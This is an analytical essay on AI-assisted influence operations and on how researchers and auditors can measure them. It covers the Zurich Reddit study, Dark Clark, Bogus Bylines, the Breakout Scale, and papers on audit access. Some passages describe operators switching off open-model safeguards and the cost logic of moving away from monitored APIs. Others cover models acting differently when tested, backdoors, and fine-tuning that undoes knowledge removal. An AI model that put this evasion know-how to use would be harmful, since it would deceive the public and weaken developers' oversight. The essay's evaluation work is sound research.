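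The researchers told the forum's moderators only after the study was over. In an email quoted in eWeek's *University Ran Secret AI Tests on Users*, they apologised for breaking the forum's rule against AI-generated comments but argued that the subject was important enough to justify the study "even if it meant disobeying the rules". The moderators told members about the experiment in late April 2025 and called it psychological manipulation, according to Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments*.

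The university at first stood by its approval of the study, though Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that the principal investigator received a warning. Reddit's chief lawyer, Ben Lee, called the study an "improper and highly unethical experiment" and said the company was considering legal action. The university then said that it was investigating and that the results would not be published, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*.

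The importance of the question doesn't explain why members weren't given a choice about bearing the risk. Someone who describes an assault to a fellow survivor is trusting that person, and here the survivor was invented. The expected benefit was also smaller than it might seem. People on r/changemyview have asked for counterarguments, so a high success rate there would be weak evidence that the models could persuade voters who haven't. Human review was a sensible precaution, but it meant the study couldn't show what the models would do unsupervised.

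### The IntelEye accounts

In September 2026 the New York Times reported on a case with much less human control. IntelEye, a Tel Aviv company founded by former employees of the spyware maker NSO Group, used agents based on the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek to post about Israeli politics before an election. Some accounts supported Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu and others opposed him. According to the Israeli news site ynet, co-founder Maor Sellek said the company had bought about 10,000 accounts and that agents had operated about 1,000 of them. The model chose the subjects and wrote the posts.

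Sellek denied that this was an influence campaign. He described it as defensive research into how people could misuse models with weak safeguards, meant to make such misuse easier to detect. He conceded that the company should have told the platforms. A Meta spokesperson called the activity an apparent coordinated attempt to create inauthentic accounts on several platforms, and said that Meta's automated systems had removed most of the accounts.

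Both descriptions could be true, since Sellek was talking about the company's purpose and Meta about its conduct. Meta's rules on coordinated false identities apply whatever the accounts post, and the people who argued with the bots were deceived either way. Accounts that support both sides can still do harm, because hundreds of invented voters can inflame an argument.

Outsiders can't establish the company's purpose from the posts alone. Better evidence would be a plan, written before the first post and approved by someone independent, that set out what the company would measure and when it would stop. According to The Jerusalem Post's summary of the *NYT* investigation, Sellek said the agents' comments hadn't been very successful at boosting engagement. Without a rate or a comparison group, readers can't learn much from that remark about DeepSeek's ability to run a campaign.

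Meta's August report also mentioned a commercial operation in Israel with a fairly sophisticated set-up. According to The Times of Israel's *Israeli firms among those experimenting with AI-powered social media bots*, this was a second, unnamed company, so the description isn't evidence about IntelEye.

### What a defensible field test would give up

A field test would be much easier to defend if the people exposed to it consented, an independent board approved it, the platform knew about it, and everyone learned the truth afterwards, but each of these conditions also makes the test less like a real influence operation.

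| Condition | What it requires | What it costs in realism |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | Adults agree to spend some weeks on a network where some accounts may be artificial | Participants are on their guard and may differ from the people a real operator would target |
| Ethics review | An independent board approves the plan and can stop the test | The board may forbid invented trauma, false voting information or a live election, none of which a real operator has to avoid |
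| Notice to platforms | The platform knows which accounts belong to the test | Staff may protect the accounts from removal or watch them unusually closely |
| Debriefing | Participants learn which accounts were artificial and which claims were false | Researchers can no longer measure how long the effect would have lasted |

Good design can reduce some of these drawbacks. Participants can agree to encounter artificial accounts without being told which accounts are artificial. A platform can tell a few managers about the test but not its detection staff, much as companies do when they hire outsiders to test their computer security. Researchers can delay the debriefing until after the last survey, if the board agrees and no false claim could hurt anyone in the meantime.

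Ethics review is necessary but not enough, since the Zurich study had its university's approval. A board that looks only at the people who receive a reply could overlook everyone else who reads it. Consent and debriefing are very difficult on an open forum, because many people read without leaving a trace and researchers cannot find them later to correct a false claim.

A closed network whose only users are recruited participants and artificial accounts would avoid this problem. The agents would have real people to respond to, so researchers could test how well a campaign adapts. They can't test this with an archive, and results from a simulated audience may be wrong. The network would still be a weak guide to how many people a campaign would reach, because it would lack the friends, habits and competing news that surround a post on a real platform.

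An open platform has those things, but a live test there would be unlikely to measure persuasion. The average effect on everyone who sees a campaign is so small that a researcher might need millions of participants to detect it, and could hardly get consent from that many people and debrief them. A smaller live test could measure how long accounts last before the platform removes them, but the platform could measure that itself using test accounts whose posts are hidden from the public.

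## What do real influence operations reveal, and to whom?

Real influence operations provide evidence that simulations and consented field tests can't, because the operators have already shown their material to the public. But the evidence is scattered. The AI developer has the prompts and account details, social media platforms have the posts and the links between accounts, and outside researchers have whatever the operation left in public view.

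A case from August 2026 shows that prompts and published content each reveal only part of an influence operation. The International Burke Institute described itself as an expert community based in Israel. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in Fortune that the people promoting it used VPNs, which disguise a user's location, to get around OpenAI's restriction on Russian users. OpenAI could see them ask ChatGPT for social media posts and for help removing wording that might reveal they spoke Russian. But the institute's articles didn't come from OpenAI's models, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts posing as a fake Israeli think tank*, so the prompts couldn't show where the operators got them. OpenAI sampled 36 articles from the website and found that 34 were copies of real academics' work.

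Anyone could have made that check. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, found at least three of its current and former experts on the institute's list of affiliates, and none of them had heard of it. OpenAI also noticed a public hint about the operators' language in an article that called Germany's traffic-light coalition "the Svetofor coalition", after the word for traffic light in Russian and several related languages. Without the account records, though, an outsider would have struggled to place the operators in Russia. The platforms could see how many people viewed the posts and which accounts behaved alike, but not the prompts.

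Even the developer's record of AI use can have gaps. OpenAI's February report, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026), warns that operators may use different AI models at different stages of their work. Logs of prompts and posts also don't record what readers came to believe.

### The Breakout Scale

Nobody can observe beliefs directly, so investigators often measure how far an operation's material has spread. They usually use the Breakout Scale, which Ben Nimmo published through the Brookings Institution in 2020. Nimmo later joined OpenAI, which uses the scale to rate the operations it disrupts. "Breakout" means that material escapes the community where the operators planted it. The table applies the scale's six categories to the hypothetical pipeline campaign.

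| Category | How far the material has spread | In the pipeline campaign |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | It stays in one community on one platform | The fake farmers post in a single Facebook group, and only that group reacts |
| 2 | It breaks out on one platform, or appears on several without breaking out on any | Other Facebook groups share the posts, or the firm also posts on X and only its own accounts respond |
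| 3 | It breaks out on several platforms | Real users share the posts in many communities on Facebook, X and Telegram |
| 4 | It crosses from social media into other media | A regional newspaper prints the farmers' story |
| 5 | Politicians, celebrities or other prominent people amplify it | A party leader repeats the story at a rally |
| 6 | It triggers a policy response or other concrete action, or includes a call for violence | The government postpones the referendum |

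Outsiders can check a rating because it needs only public evidence of spread. OpenAI's ratings since 2024 give a rough history. According to The Decoder, no network in the company's first report on influence operations, in May 2024, was rated above Category 2. The Burke Institute reached the lower end of Category 3.

The evidence for a rating can be weak. In October 2024 OpenAI put an operation called Stop News in Category 3, largely because of several apparent "information partnerships". When OpenAI (2025) looked again, the operation's core "Newstop Africa" account on X had 172 followers, and none of its posts had more than four retweets. Its YouTube channel had about 255,000 views across 50 videos, but many views on one channel don't amount to a breakout, and OpenAI found no sign that anyone had re-shared the videos or cited them in the media.

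The categories are also ranks rather than quantities. A remark by one politician can lift an operation to Category 5 even if few people hear it, while a Category 3 operation may have reached millions. The categories don't record how much money or effort an operation took either, so they can't show whether an AI model made it easier.

A more basic objection is that some operations don't need to spread. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations*, a 2026 paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, argues that the scale works well only for operations that seek virality. It cites a business that Anthropic reported in April 2025, which ran fake political personas for paying clients. The business used Claude to write comments and to decide when each persona should comment on, like or share other people's posts. Anthropic concluded that investigators needed additional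 frameworks "centered around relationship building and community integration".

In the pipeline case, one fake farmer could spend six months making friends in a village chat group and then persuade fifty of them to stay at home on polling day. The operation would remain in Category 1 even though it might decide a close local vote. The 2026 paper proposes a framework that also covers integration into communities, conversations between individuals and AI, and information contained in the models. These are sensible things to look for, but outsiders can observe them less easily than a newspaper article because the evidence is in private chats and developers' logs. The paper's claim that the framework measures such operations accurately is hard to test without an independent measure of their impact.

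### What OpenAI found in Dark Clark's reports

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026, describes the company's first Category 5 case. OpenAI named the operation Dark Clark, after Mia Clark, a fictitious manager. According to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation*, the operation came from Russia, mainly tried to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America, and interfered in the domestic politics of several countries there.

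The operators used ChatGPT mainly to write reports to their superiors rather than propaganda, according to KJZZ's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns*. These reports gave OpenAI an unusual view of how the operation was managed. Some discussed staff pay, hiring and firing at the Social Research Center, which presented itself as a research platform on relations between India and Latin America. From this, OpenAI inferred that the operators probably controlled the centre, rather than simply working for it or watching it, according to 24 Chasa's *OpenAI*.

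An outsider would have struggled to reach that conclusion from the website. The centre published more than 60 articles, according to the analyst Olga Lautman in *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network*. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that much of this was original work by local researchers, who apparently didn't know they were working for Russians. AI-text detectors would have found little, and a plagiarism search like the one that exposed the Burke Institute might have found nothing.

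The reports also included claims of success, which OpenAI compared with press coverage, fact-checks and official denials. Glavcom's *Від фальшивих листів до аудіофейків*, a Ukrainian account of the findings, describes several of the episodes. The table combines these episodes with details from the other news accounts.

| What the operators claimed | What public sources show | What remains uncertain |
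|---|---|---|
| They posed as an education authority in Lima and got schools to hold events featuring Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whose movement killed Poles and Jews | A Peruvian outlet reported one such event. After a Polish news report, a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested an entry ban on Bandera's supporters | How many schools took part |
| They used a forged email address to get schools in Ecuador to swear loyalty to the president and to Erik Prince, the former head of the military company Blackwater | Local media described a matching episode, and the education ministry issued a denial | Who sent the emails |
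| They spread a fake recording of a Bolivian water company employee, who warned of a state of emergency and a cut in supply | The Bolivian government denied the story | Who made the recording, and how many people believed it |
| They were behind graffiti against Argentina's president, Javier Milei, and a false story that he had bought Cartier collars for his dogs | Earlier reports had linked both to Politology, a Russian influence network | Whether the operators belonged to Politology or took credit for its work |

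The public evidence is good for showing that something happened and that people reacted, but much weaker for showing that these operators caused it. For example, a ministry's denial shows that a fake was circulating, but the ministry may not know who made it.

### Why the operators' word counts for little

The operators had reason to exaggerate in their internal reports, since their superiors read them. According to OpenAI's report, as quoted by CNA, they also had ChatGPT look for local events they could pass off as their own work. So when an internal report matches a news story, the operators may only have read the news.

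Some invented numbers show how little a claim of success is worth in these conditions. Suppose the operators really caused 20% of the incidents that they might mention, and that they claim 95% of the incidents they caused and 60% of those they didn't. The probability that they caused an incident they claim is then

(0.20 × 0.95) / (0.20 × 0.95 + 0.80 × 0.60) ≈ 0.28

The claim raises the probability only from 20% to 28%. A prompt in which the operators draft the forged letter would raise it far more, if the prompt was dated before the schools received the letter. KJZZ reports that the operators generated some fake material with OpenAI's tools, but that this was a minority of their use, so the evidence of authorship is probably better for some episodes than for others.

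The Category 5 rating rests on signs that the campaign had prompted politicians in several countries to comment. The rating fairly describes the campaign's spread if OpenAI identified the right operators, but it is a poor measure of what AI contributed. The Peruvian story spread because the operators impersonated officials, real schools responded, and the subject touched on an old quarrel between Poles and Ukrainians. OpenAI likened the think tank to a 2020 Russian operation that posed as an independent news outlet two years before ChatGPT existed.

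OpenAI couldn't identify the organisation behind Dark Clark, but the accounts had asked ChatGPT about Politology much more often than about any other Russian organisation. Lautman describes how outside investigators at INPACT had separately found invoices showing that Politology paid for ChatGPT and Claude subscriptions. These findings are consistent with Politology running Dark Clark, but the investigators didn't establish that the subscriptions belonged to the Dark Clark accounts, and the people using those accounts could have asked about Politology without belonging to it.

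### Nearly 100 articles under seven false names

The other operation in the October report, Bogus Bylines, originated in Iran, and much of its output is public. OpenAI identified nearly 100 articles, most of them about US-Iran relations, published in about a dozen outlets between July 2025 and October 2026. They appeared under the names of seven fictitious journalists, presented as American or Western. At least one of these personas had social media accounts that platform transparency settings showed were based in Iran.

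OpenAI learned from the prompts how the articles got into print. According to Digital Trends' *ChatGPT is already being weaponized to publish war propaganda in US newsrooms*, the operators asked ChatGPT to check each draft against a publication's submission requirements, suggest edits, and then write an email pitching the article to the editor. Honest freelance writers make the same requests every day. A model could refuse every request for propaganda in a researcher's test and still comply with these requests.

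The number of articles published is a poor measure of how many editors the operators fooled. On Daily Kos, a progressive American site, the persona posted in a community section that staff don't review before publication. The Port St. Joe Star, a Florida newspaper, got one article through PeaceVoice, a supplier of opinion pieces that it had used for years. The publisher trusted the supplier and didn't check the writer. But the Middle East Monitor, a British outlet, published at least 21 articles by four of the false authors, according to an NBC count cited by KJZZ, and now says it is reviewing its submissions process.

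OpenAI placed the articles in Category 4. The same operators also used ChatGPT to write social media comments about the war in English and Persian, with much less success. The comments typically drew single- or double-digit numbers of likes, views and replies, many of them from the operation's own accounts. The operators' internal reports used a misleading calculation that made the impact look greater. OpenAI thought their activity was consistent with that of a commercial contractor, which would have a reason to exaggerate its results to a client.

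Darren Linvill, who studies online influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that AI was more than a shortcut for the Iranian operators because it helped them write in language authentic enough for legitimate outlets. He thought they would have struggled much more a few years ago. This is an informed judgement about uplift, but nobody has a comparable group of Iranian propagandists who worked without AI to check it against.

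### A propaganda site before and after AI

Linvill and his colleagues had already found a partial substitute for such a comparison group. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett, Linvill and Warren, 2025), published in PNAS Nexus, examined DCWeekly, a website with ties to Russia that posed as an American news outlet. In September 2023 the site began using an OpenAI model to rewrite other outlets' articles. Because DCWeekly's articles were public and dated, the researchers could compare its output before and after the change without the developer's logs.

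After the site adopted AI, it published more articles on a wider range of subjects. In a survey experiment, readers found articles from after the change about as persuasive as earlier ones. The operators therefore increased their output without an apparent loss of quality, and that finding is more useful for assessing uplift than a Breakout Scale category would be.

The main weakness is that a before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of AI from the effects of anything else that changed at the same time. The site may have hired more people, or had more news to copy once the war in Gaza began that October. The survey also tested people who had been given the articles to read, not the site's actual readers. And the method works only if researchers can tell when an operation adopted AI, which becomes harder as operators leave fewer traces of using it.

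### Agents that leave no API logs

OpenAI could investigate Dark Clark and Bogus Bylines because the operators used its servers. Some operators in 2026 avoided those servers. According to an account carried by The Indian Express, based largely on unnamed US officials and security researchers, state-backed campaigns from Iran and China ran AI agents on Chinese open-weight models, as did the Israeli company IntelEye. In most cases, the operators had switched off the safeguards that would normally stop a model from creating fake accounts or manipulating discussions.

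The agents opened fake accounts on platforms such as Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok and filled them with false posts about politics and current events. The Iranian campaign targeted Americans in the first half of the year. Nearly 80,000 people followed its accounts, which posed as ordinary residents of large cities, spread memes and criticism of the Republican Party, and tagged journalists and politicians in their comments.

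Investigators have no prompts to examine, so they rely on the platforms' account data, intelligence agencies and public posts, which limits what is known about these campaigns. The officials' claim that the agents worked with minimal human involvement is plausible, but accounts and posts are weak evidence of it, because the public trace is the same whether or not a person approves each post. The follower count doesn't determine a Breakout Scale category either, because it doesn't show whether anyone shared the material. The public description of the Chinese campaign gives almost no detail.

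Operators from both countries still use hosted models. Bogus Bylines relied partly on ChatGPT, and OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes a network of Chinese origin that used ChatGPT in a covert campaign against building American data centres.

### When does monitoring push an operator to an open model?

An operator's choice between a hosted and an open-weight model is partly a matter of cost. Musser (2023), in *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations*, models a propagandist whose staff review a model's drafts and post the usable ones. If the hosted model is better, the operator saves labour by discarding fewer drafts. But the developer may detect the account, and then someone has to spend time setting up a new one. The hosted model is cheaper as long as

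λ × P < (w / (α × L) + IC) × (p₁ − p₂) / p₂

On the left, λ is the chance that an output leads to detection and P is what each detection costs the operator. On the right, w is the hourly wage, L is the number of posts a person can write in an hour, and α is how many times faster it is to produce and review a draft with the model than to write a post by hand. IC is the cost of generating one output with the model. The shares of usable drafts are p₁ for the hosted model and p₂ for the open one.

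From reported wages and quotas at Russian operations, Musser puts the average cost of a handwritten post (w / L) at $0.44. If reviewing is five times faster than writing, it costs about $0.09 per draft, and a cent for running the model brings the total to $0.10. Musser assumes that a worker needs between half an hour and two hours to recover from a detection, which costs $6.84 on average. Suppose 90% of the hosted model's drafts are usable, compared with 81% of the open model's:

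- Advantage of the hosted model per draft: $0.10 × (0.90 − 0.81) / 0.81 ≈ $0.011
- Detection rate at which that advantage disappears: $0.011 / $6.84 ≈ 0.16%

The open model is cheaper once the developer catches the operator more than about once in every 600 outputs. Musser's own simulations give a similar threshold of roughly 0.2% for an open model 90% as good as the hosted one.

Monitoring can raise an operator's costs only until switching to an open model becomes cheaper. If the only alternative were to write everything by hand, monitoring could add up to about $3.5 million to the cost of a campaign of ten million posts. With a slightly worse open model available, Musser estimates that it adds less than $250,000. If the two models are equally good, any effective monitoring makes the open one cheaper.

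Two changes since 2023, automation and publicity, probably lower the threshold. Agents that post without human review remove most of the labour cost, and if only the cent for running the model is left, the threshold in the example falls to about 0.016%. Musser counts a detection as about an hour of lost work, but Dark Clark's operators lost their false identities, and the press described their methods. If exposure costs an operator a thousand times as much as a new account, the threshold falls to about one detection in 600,000 outputs.

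The calculation leaves out the fixed cost of setting up an open model, which may keep small operations on hosted ones. It also covers only the production of text, and Musser notes that maintaining a network of fake accounts often costs more. Convenience matters too, since the Russian operators used VPNs to reach a chatbot and had it write their office reports. Still, the operators with the most to lose from exposure have the strongest reason to avoid a monitored API, so developers' threat reports are likely to under-represent them.

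### The American midterms of November 2026

The midterm elections on 3 November 2026 passed without major disruption, after months of warnings about foreign operations that used AI. CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway*, published afterwards, reports that US intelligence agencies found that Russia, Iran and others tried to influence voters, but that these efforts appeared minimal overall. The expected surge in foreign activity around election day did not happen, and there was no sign that anyone had hacked voting systems or altered ballot counts.

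Several campaigns did come to light. Graphika, a firm that analyses social networks, found three groups of China-linked accounts on X that drew most of their attention from within their own circles, which would put them near the bottom of the Breakout Scale. Another firm, Alethea, reported that the Russian operation Doppelgänger targeted the American, Israeli and French elections at once in early October. It used more than 50 fake accounts, over 150,000 posts on X and more than 1,000 bots to boost the posts. The articles from Bogus Bylines also circulated, though most were about relations with Iran rather than the midterms.

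The most visible AI material was domestic and open. The Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, identified close to 300 AI-generated advertisements, most of them with Republican sponsors. It put spending on them at more than $187 million, up from about $50,000 in 2024. One showed the Texas Democrat James Talarico defacing a Bible, but he still won. The Democrats' large victory was in line with many polls, but the advertisements and the foreign campaigns may still have had an effect. Nobody knows what the margins would have been without them, and a half-point effect would go unnoticed in a landslide.

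The failure to find a large foreign campaign is stronger evidence about public platforms than about private ones. A campaign on the scale of Doppelgänger is hard to hide on X, where analysts can collect the posts, but falsehoods in private messaging apps are much harder to track. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist at the National University of Singapore, told CNA that some attempts might have been stopped quietly, that others might surface much later, and that people who were targeted have reasons not to disclose it. Fewer people were also looking for campaigns, because the US government cut back its election protection teams in 2025 and social media companies reduced their safety staff in recent years. Saifuddin Ahmed, a communication researcher at Nanyang Technological University, thought it was too early to say whether the election safeguards had worked, partly because researchers depend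 on the platforms for the data needed to judge them.

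## Which further kinds of access would answer what an API cannot?

Much of what outsiders want to know about AI-assisted campaigns is on AI developers' servers, but a researcher with an API account sees only the replies to her own requests. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that outside auditors need more access than this. Their paper covers all kinds of AI systems, so only part of the argument applies to persuasion.

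### The argument against black-box audits

The argument has six main premises:

1. An auditor can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs. She has to guess which ones matter, and she will miss failures that ordinary tests don't trigger.
2. She can't study the parts of the system separately, such as the model and the filters around it.
3. Her choice of inputs biases the results. A developer who knows the tests can also train a model to pass them without fixing the underlying flaw.
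4. A model's explanations of its own answers are often wrong about what produced them, so asking it doesn't fill the gap.
5. White-box tools can fill some of it. Auditors can search for failures more efficiently, look for particular knowledge inside the model, and use fine-tuning to bring out abilities that earlier training suppressed.
6. Developers can give auditors this access while keeping the risk of leaks low.

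Casper and colleagues conclude that white-box access and "outside-the-box" access (to code, documentation, training data and the developer's own test results) both allow much more scrutiny than black-box access. They also warn that a weak audit can do harm by giving the public unjustified confidence in a system.

The first premise is the strongest. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible inputs of 20 tokens, far more than the number of particles in the known universe. If a failure occurs on a share f of inputs, the chance that n random tests will find it at least once is

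1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

Running 10,000 random tests gives about a 1% chance of finding a failure that occurs on one input in a million. A backdoor, a behaviour that someone has trained a model to show only after a particular trigger, may be so rare that no feasible number of random tests would find it.

The evidence for the last two premises is more mixed. Casper and colleagues accept that some black-box attacks on language models are competitive with white-box ones, and that thoroughly analyzing a large model's internals is still an open challenge. They also describe designing an API that gives auditors deep, flexible and secure access as an open area of research.

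### Which parts apply to persuasion?

Black-box access is enough to measure a model's average persuasive effect in one configuration, but not to find the most persuasive configuration. The first premise is about rare failures, so it does not apply to an average effect. The precision of a persuasion experiment depends on its participants, not on the number of possible inputs.

An API customer who gets no usable campaign article may not know whether a filter stopped the request or the model declined it. An evaluator who can see the filters' decisions, or switch the filters off, can measure separately how often each happens. She can then estimate what would happen if an operator got past only the filters or only the model's refusals.

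Casper and colleagues report no persuasion experiment, and their closest example is a hypothetical audit for sycophancy, a model's tendency to pander to the user's views. A black-box auditor could only collect examples and check them for pandering. A white-box auditor could test whether a classifier can tell from the model's internal state if the user has revealed herself to be conservative or liberal. If it can't, the model probably isn't adjusting its answers to her politics, though a simple classifier may miss information that the model uses. If it can, the model may still not be pandering, because it can represent a user's politics internally without adjusting its answers to them.

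Jaipersaud, Krueger and Lubana (2025), in *How Do LLMs Persuade?*, applied this kind of classifier, called a linear probe, to persuasive conversations. A probe takes the list of numbers h that represents a model's internal state at some point in a conversation and computes

probabilities = softmax(W × h + b)

Training determines the values of W and b, and the softmax function turns the results into probabilities that add up to 1. The researchers trained separate probes to detect successful persuasion, the listener's personality and the type of appeal, using about 100 synthetic examples for each category. They tested the probes on AI-written dialogues and on real conversations in which one person asked another to give to charity.

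The probes could identify the moment when someone refused to donate. Signs of persuasion appeared mostly in the middle of the human conversations but in the last one or two turns of the AI-written ones. The probes also made simple mistakes, such as treating a friendly "Have a nice day!" as a sign of success.

However, the internal states came from a small open-weight Llama model that read the finished transcripts, not from the model that wrote them, so anyone with transcripts from an API could do the same analysis. Jaipersaud and colleagues did not test probes on the persuading model itself, but they expect probes to be most useful there. Such probes might show, for instance, whether the model's internal states reflected a user's anxiety before it appealed to fear.

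Access to token probabilities is more modest, but it could help researchers study manipulation. Charnock and colleagues point out that evaluators can use these probabilities to estimate a model's tendencies directly instead of sampling many replies. If a model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of opening its reply with a particular threat, a researcher needs about 100,000 replies to estimate that chance with a standard error of 10% of its value. With the probabilities, she can calculate it from a single reply. But this works only for exact wordings, and a model can express the same threat in many ways. Sharing the probabilities is also a risk for the developer, because evaluators may be able to work out the model's size and architecture from them.

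### The case for black-box access as the minimum

Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, argue that an auditor needs at least black-box access to the trained model. They compare this with access to the training data, the training procedure and the model's "skeleton" (its architecture without the weights). Those three can suggest problems, but the same data or architecture can produce models that behave very differently. Only the trained model provides direct evidence of its behaviour, and black-box access is the weakest form of access to it.

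They also see practical advantages in black-box tests, which reveal few trade secrets, work on models with different designs, and can cover situations that haven't arisen yet. Stronger access brings an auditor closer to being able to rebuild the system, which could take away the developer's competitive advantage or help an attacker exploit weaknesses.

The finding that Claude could raise more money for charity than professional canvassers is a good argument for testing persuasion through an API. Access to the training data would not have revealed this, and testing the model alone would have left out any hidden instructions that affect what users see.

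Black-box results are faithful to a system's behaviour in practice only if the developer supplies the same version to auditors and users, and if the model doesn't behave differently when it detects a test. Cen and Alur therefore overstate their case when they call these results "guaranteed to be faithful to how the AI system would behave in practice". Their paper also leaves to future work the problem of guaranteeing that audit evidence reflects how a system behaves once deployed.

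Cen and Alur decide when an auditor needs more access by treating an audit as a hypothesis test of whether a system exceeds a limit. Suppose a regulator sets a limit of 5 points on the average attitude change that a political chatbot may cause, and a study estimates the change at 6 points, with a standard error of 1.5. The chatbot passes if the regulator presumes compliance, because a 1-point excess could easily be chance, but fails on the same data if the regulator presumes non-compliance. The presumption also affects access, since a developer that passes by default has no reason to help an auditor collect better evidence.

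A rule about worst-case harm has a different form:

g(f) = (largest harm from any input in a set S) − (permitted harm)

One sufficiently harmful output proves a violation, but if the input set S is too large to test in full, harmless outputs can't prove compliance without further assumptions. The two papers agree on this, and Cen and Alur accept that black-box access is not always sufficient. They add that such access can't show a developer's intentions or whether its staff followed good practice.

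The remaining disagreement is mainly about the default level of access. Cen and Alur would begin with black-box tests and add access when a test requires it, while Casper and colleagues worry that black-box audits will become the accepted norm. Cen and Alur's approach suits influence operations better, because some of the questions can be answered from text alone and others require records unrelated to the model's internals. Casper and colleagues' worry is still reasonable, since a developer could offer an API account and call the result a full audit.

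### What altering a model adds

Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested one benefit of deeper access in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*. Like a default persuasion score, the worst output that evaluators find is only a lower bound, because an untried input might produce something worse. Che and colleagues followed the engineering principle of testing a structure under more stress than it should ever face. Besides looking for inputs that bring out harmful behaviour, they altered the model's weights or its internal state while it ran. Altering the model shows directly what someone could do with an open-weight or stolen model, and may also give a cautious estimate of what an undiscovered input could bring out.

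The researchers started with Llama 3 8B, an open-weight model, and applied eight methods meant to remove hazardous knowledge of biology. Including versions saved at different stages of training and one public model, they had 65 models. They then tried to recover the knowledge with five kinds of attack through inputs and six kinds of alteration to the models, and measured the results with multiple-choice questions.

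The original model answered 70% of questions correctly. The removal method with the best overall score cut this to 26%, about the same as guessing. The best input attack raised accuracy only to 28%, while the best alteration to the model raised it to 66%, so someone who tested only inputs might have wrongly concluded that the knowledge was gone. Within 16 training steps, fine-tuning undid every removal method that left the model generally useful.

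For 64 of the 65 models, the better of two types of fine-tuning recovered at least as much knowledge as the best input attack. In a harder check, team members from the UK AI Security Institute ran an input attack that their co-authors couldn't see, and fine-tuning did at least as well for 60 of the 65. Fine-tuning therefore gives a useful, cautious estimate of how much knowledge input attacks can recover. It isn't an upper bound, because it fell short of the hidden attack for five models and nobody can test it against attacks that don't exist yet.

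The experiments all used versions of one fairly small model and tested biology knowledge and refusals, not persuasion. The biology results may not transfer to persuasion, because fine-tuning only had to uncover knowledge that was still in the model, and developers don't usually try to remove a model's ability to argue. Hackenburg and colleagues' fine-tuning on persuasive conversations also had little effect. Altering a model would probably do more to make it willing to run a campaign than to make its arguments more persuasive.

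A developer can also give evaluators access to a helpful-only version of a model, which isn't trained to refuse harmful requests, without sharing its weights. The case for access to a closed model's weights is therefore weaker for influence operations than for hidden knowledge of biology. With open-weight models, testers should also test altered versions, because operators can alter the models too.

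### Matching access to the question

The table gives the least access that would answer each of five questions about a closed model.

| Question | Least access that answers it | Main risk to the developer | A way to reduce the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will it refuse? | An ordinary API account | Leakage of weaknesses in the safeguards | A registered research account and confidential reporting |
| Can it persuade? | API use of a fixed version, permission for the experiment, and human participants | Leakage of the instructions that worked best | Encrypted transcripts that only named staff can open |
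| Could it run a campaign if unrestricted? | The helpful-only version with filters off, on a simulated platform | Misuse of an unguarded model, or theft of the login | Supervised sessions, a log of every request, and accounts that expire |
| Could someone train it to persuade better? | Fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data, and several drafts of each reply for a reward model to choose from | Leakage of the trained version or of details about the model's design | Training on the developer's servers or on site, with deletion afterwards |
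| Is anyone using it this way now? | Usage records | Exposure of user data | Searches that the developer runs and reports as counts, with on-site review of redacted samples |

None of these questions requires evaluators to hold a copy of the weights. Even for the fourth, a developer can run the training on its own servers. Casper and colleagues call the fullest version of this arrangement "de facto white-box access", where auditors can run any analysis on a model but can't copy its parameters. They also describe a proposal in which auditors develop tests on a mock model and then submit them to be run on the real one. Under either arrangement, some intermediate results could still let an auditor reconstruct parameters.

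Alternatively, evaluators can work at the developer's offices. Casper and colleagues compare this to nuclear inspection, for which the International Atomic Energy Agency employs more than 300 inspectors. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests "clean rooms" like those used in company mergers, where a separate team examines confidential material under strict rules. It also describes secure enclaves, protected areas of hardware where an evaluator can test a model without seeing its weights and without the developer seeing the tests. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried such enclaves, but only with small systems that were not in commercial use. According to Charnock and colleagues, no outside evaluator had piloted white-box access to a closed model by January 2026.

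Outside researchers also need enough time with a model. Charnock and colleagues treat time as a separate dimension of access and report that outside evaluators had only a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. A week may be enough to count refusals or run a simulated campaign, but not to find out whether people's opinions remain changed months after a conversation.

Usage records are the hardest to share safely. Suppose a developer has 100 million conversations, 1,000 of which belong to influence operations, and its detection software flags 90% of those and 0.1% of the rest. The software will flag 900 real cases and about 100,000 innocent conversations. The developer therefore can't simply report the number flagged, and an evaluator who reads flagged conversations at random will see about 110 innocent ones for each real case. Searching for groups of linked accounts should increase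 the share of real cases, but someone still has to read private conversations to confirm the result.

### What the weights leave out

An evaluator with a complete copy of the weights could generate any reply the model might give but still wouldn't know its effect on society. In simplified form, that effect is a sum over every request and every text the model might write in response:

total effect = sum of (number of requests) × (chance of this text in reply) × (people who see it) × (average change in each person)

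The weights determine only the second factor. The others depend on the model's users, the platforms that carry the text and the people who read it.

For example, two marketing firms might use identical models to write about the pipeline. The first publishes 1,000 articles on websites where each gets 20 readers, and the second places one article in a newspaper with 200,000 readers. The second firm reaches up to ten times as many people with a thousandth of the text, but nothing inside the model distinguishes the two campaigns.

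The same text can also change different readers by different amounts. Jaipersaud and colleagues cite psychological theories that attribute persuasion mainly to the recipient, though other theories emphasise the speaker or the message. A probe might reveal a model's prediction that an argument will work on a particular voter, but that prediction could be wrong.

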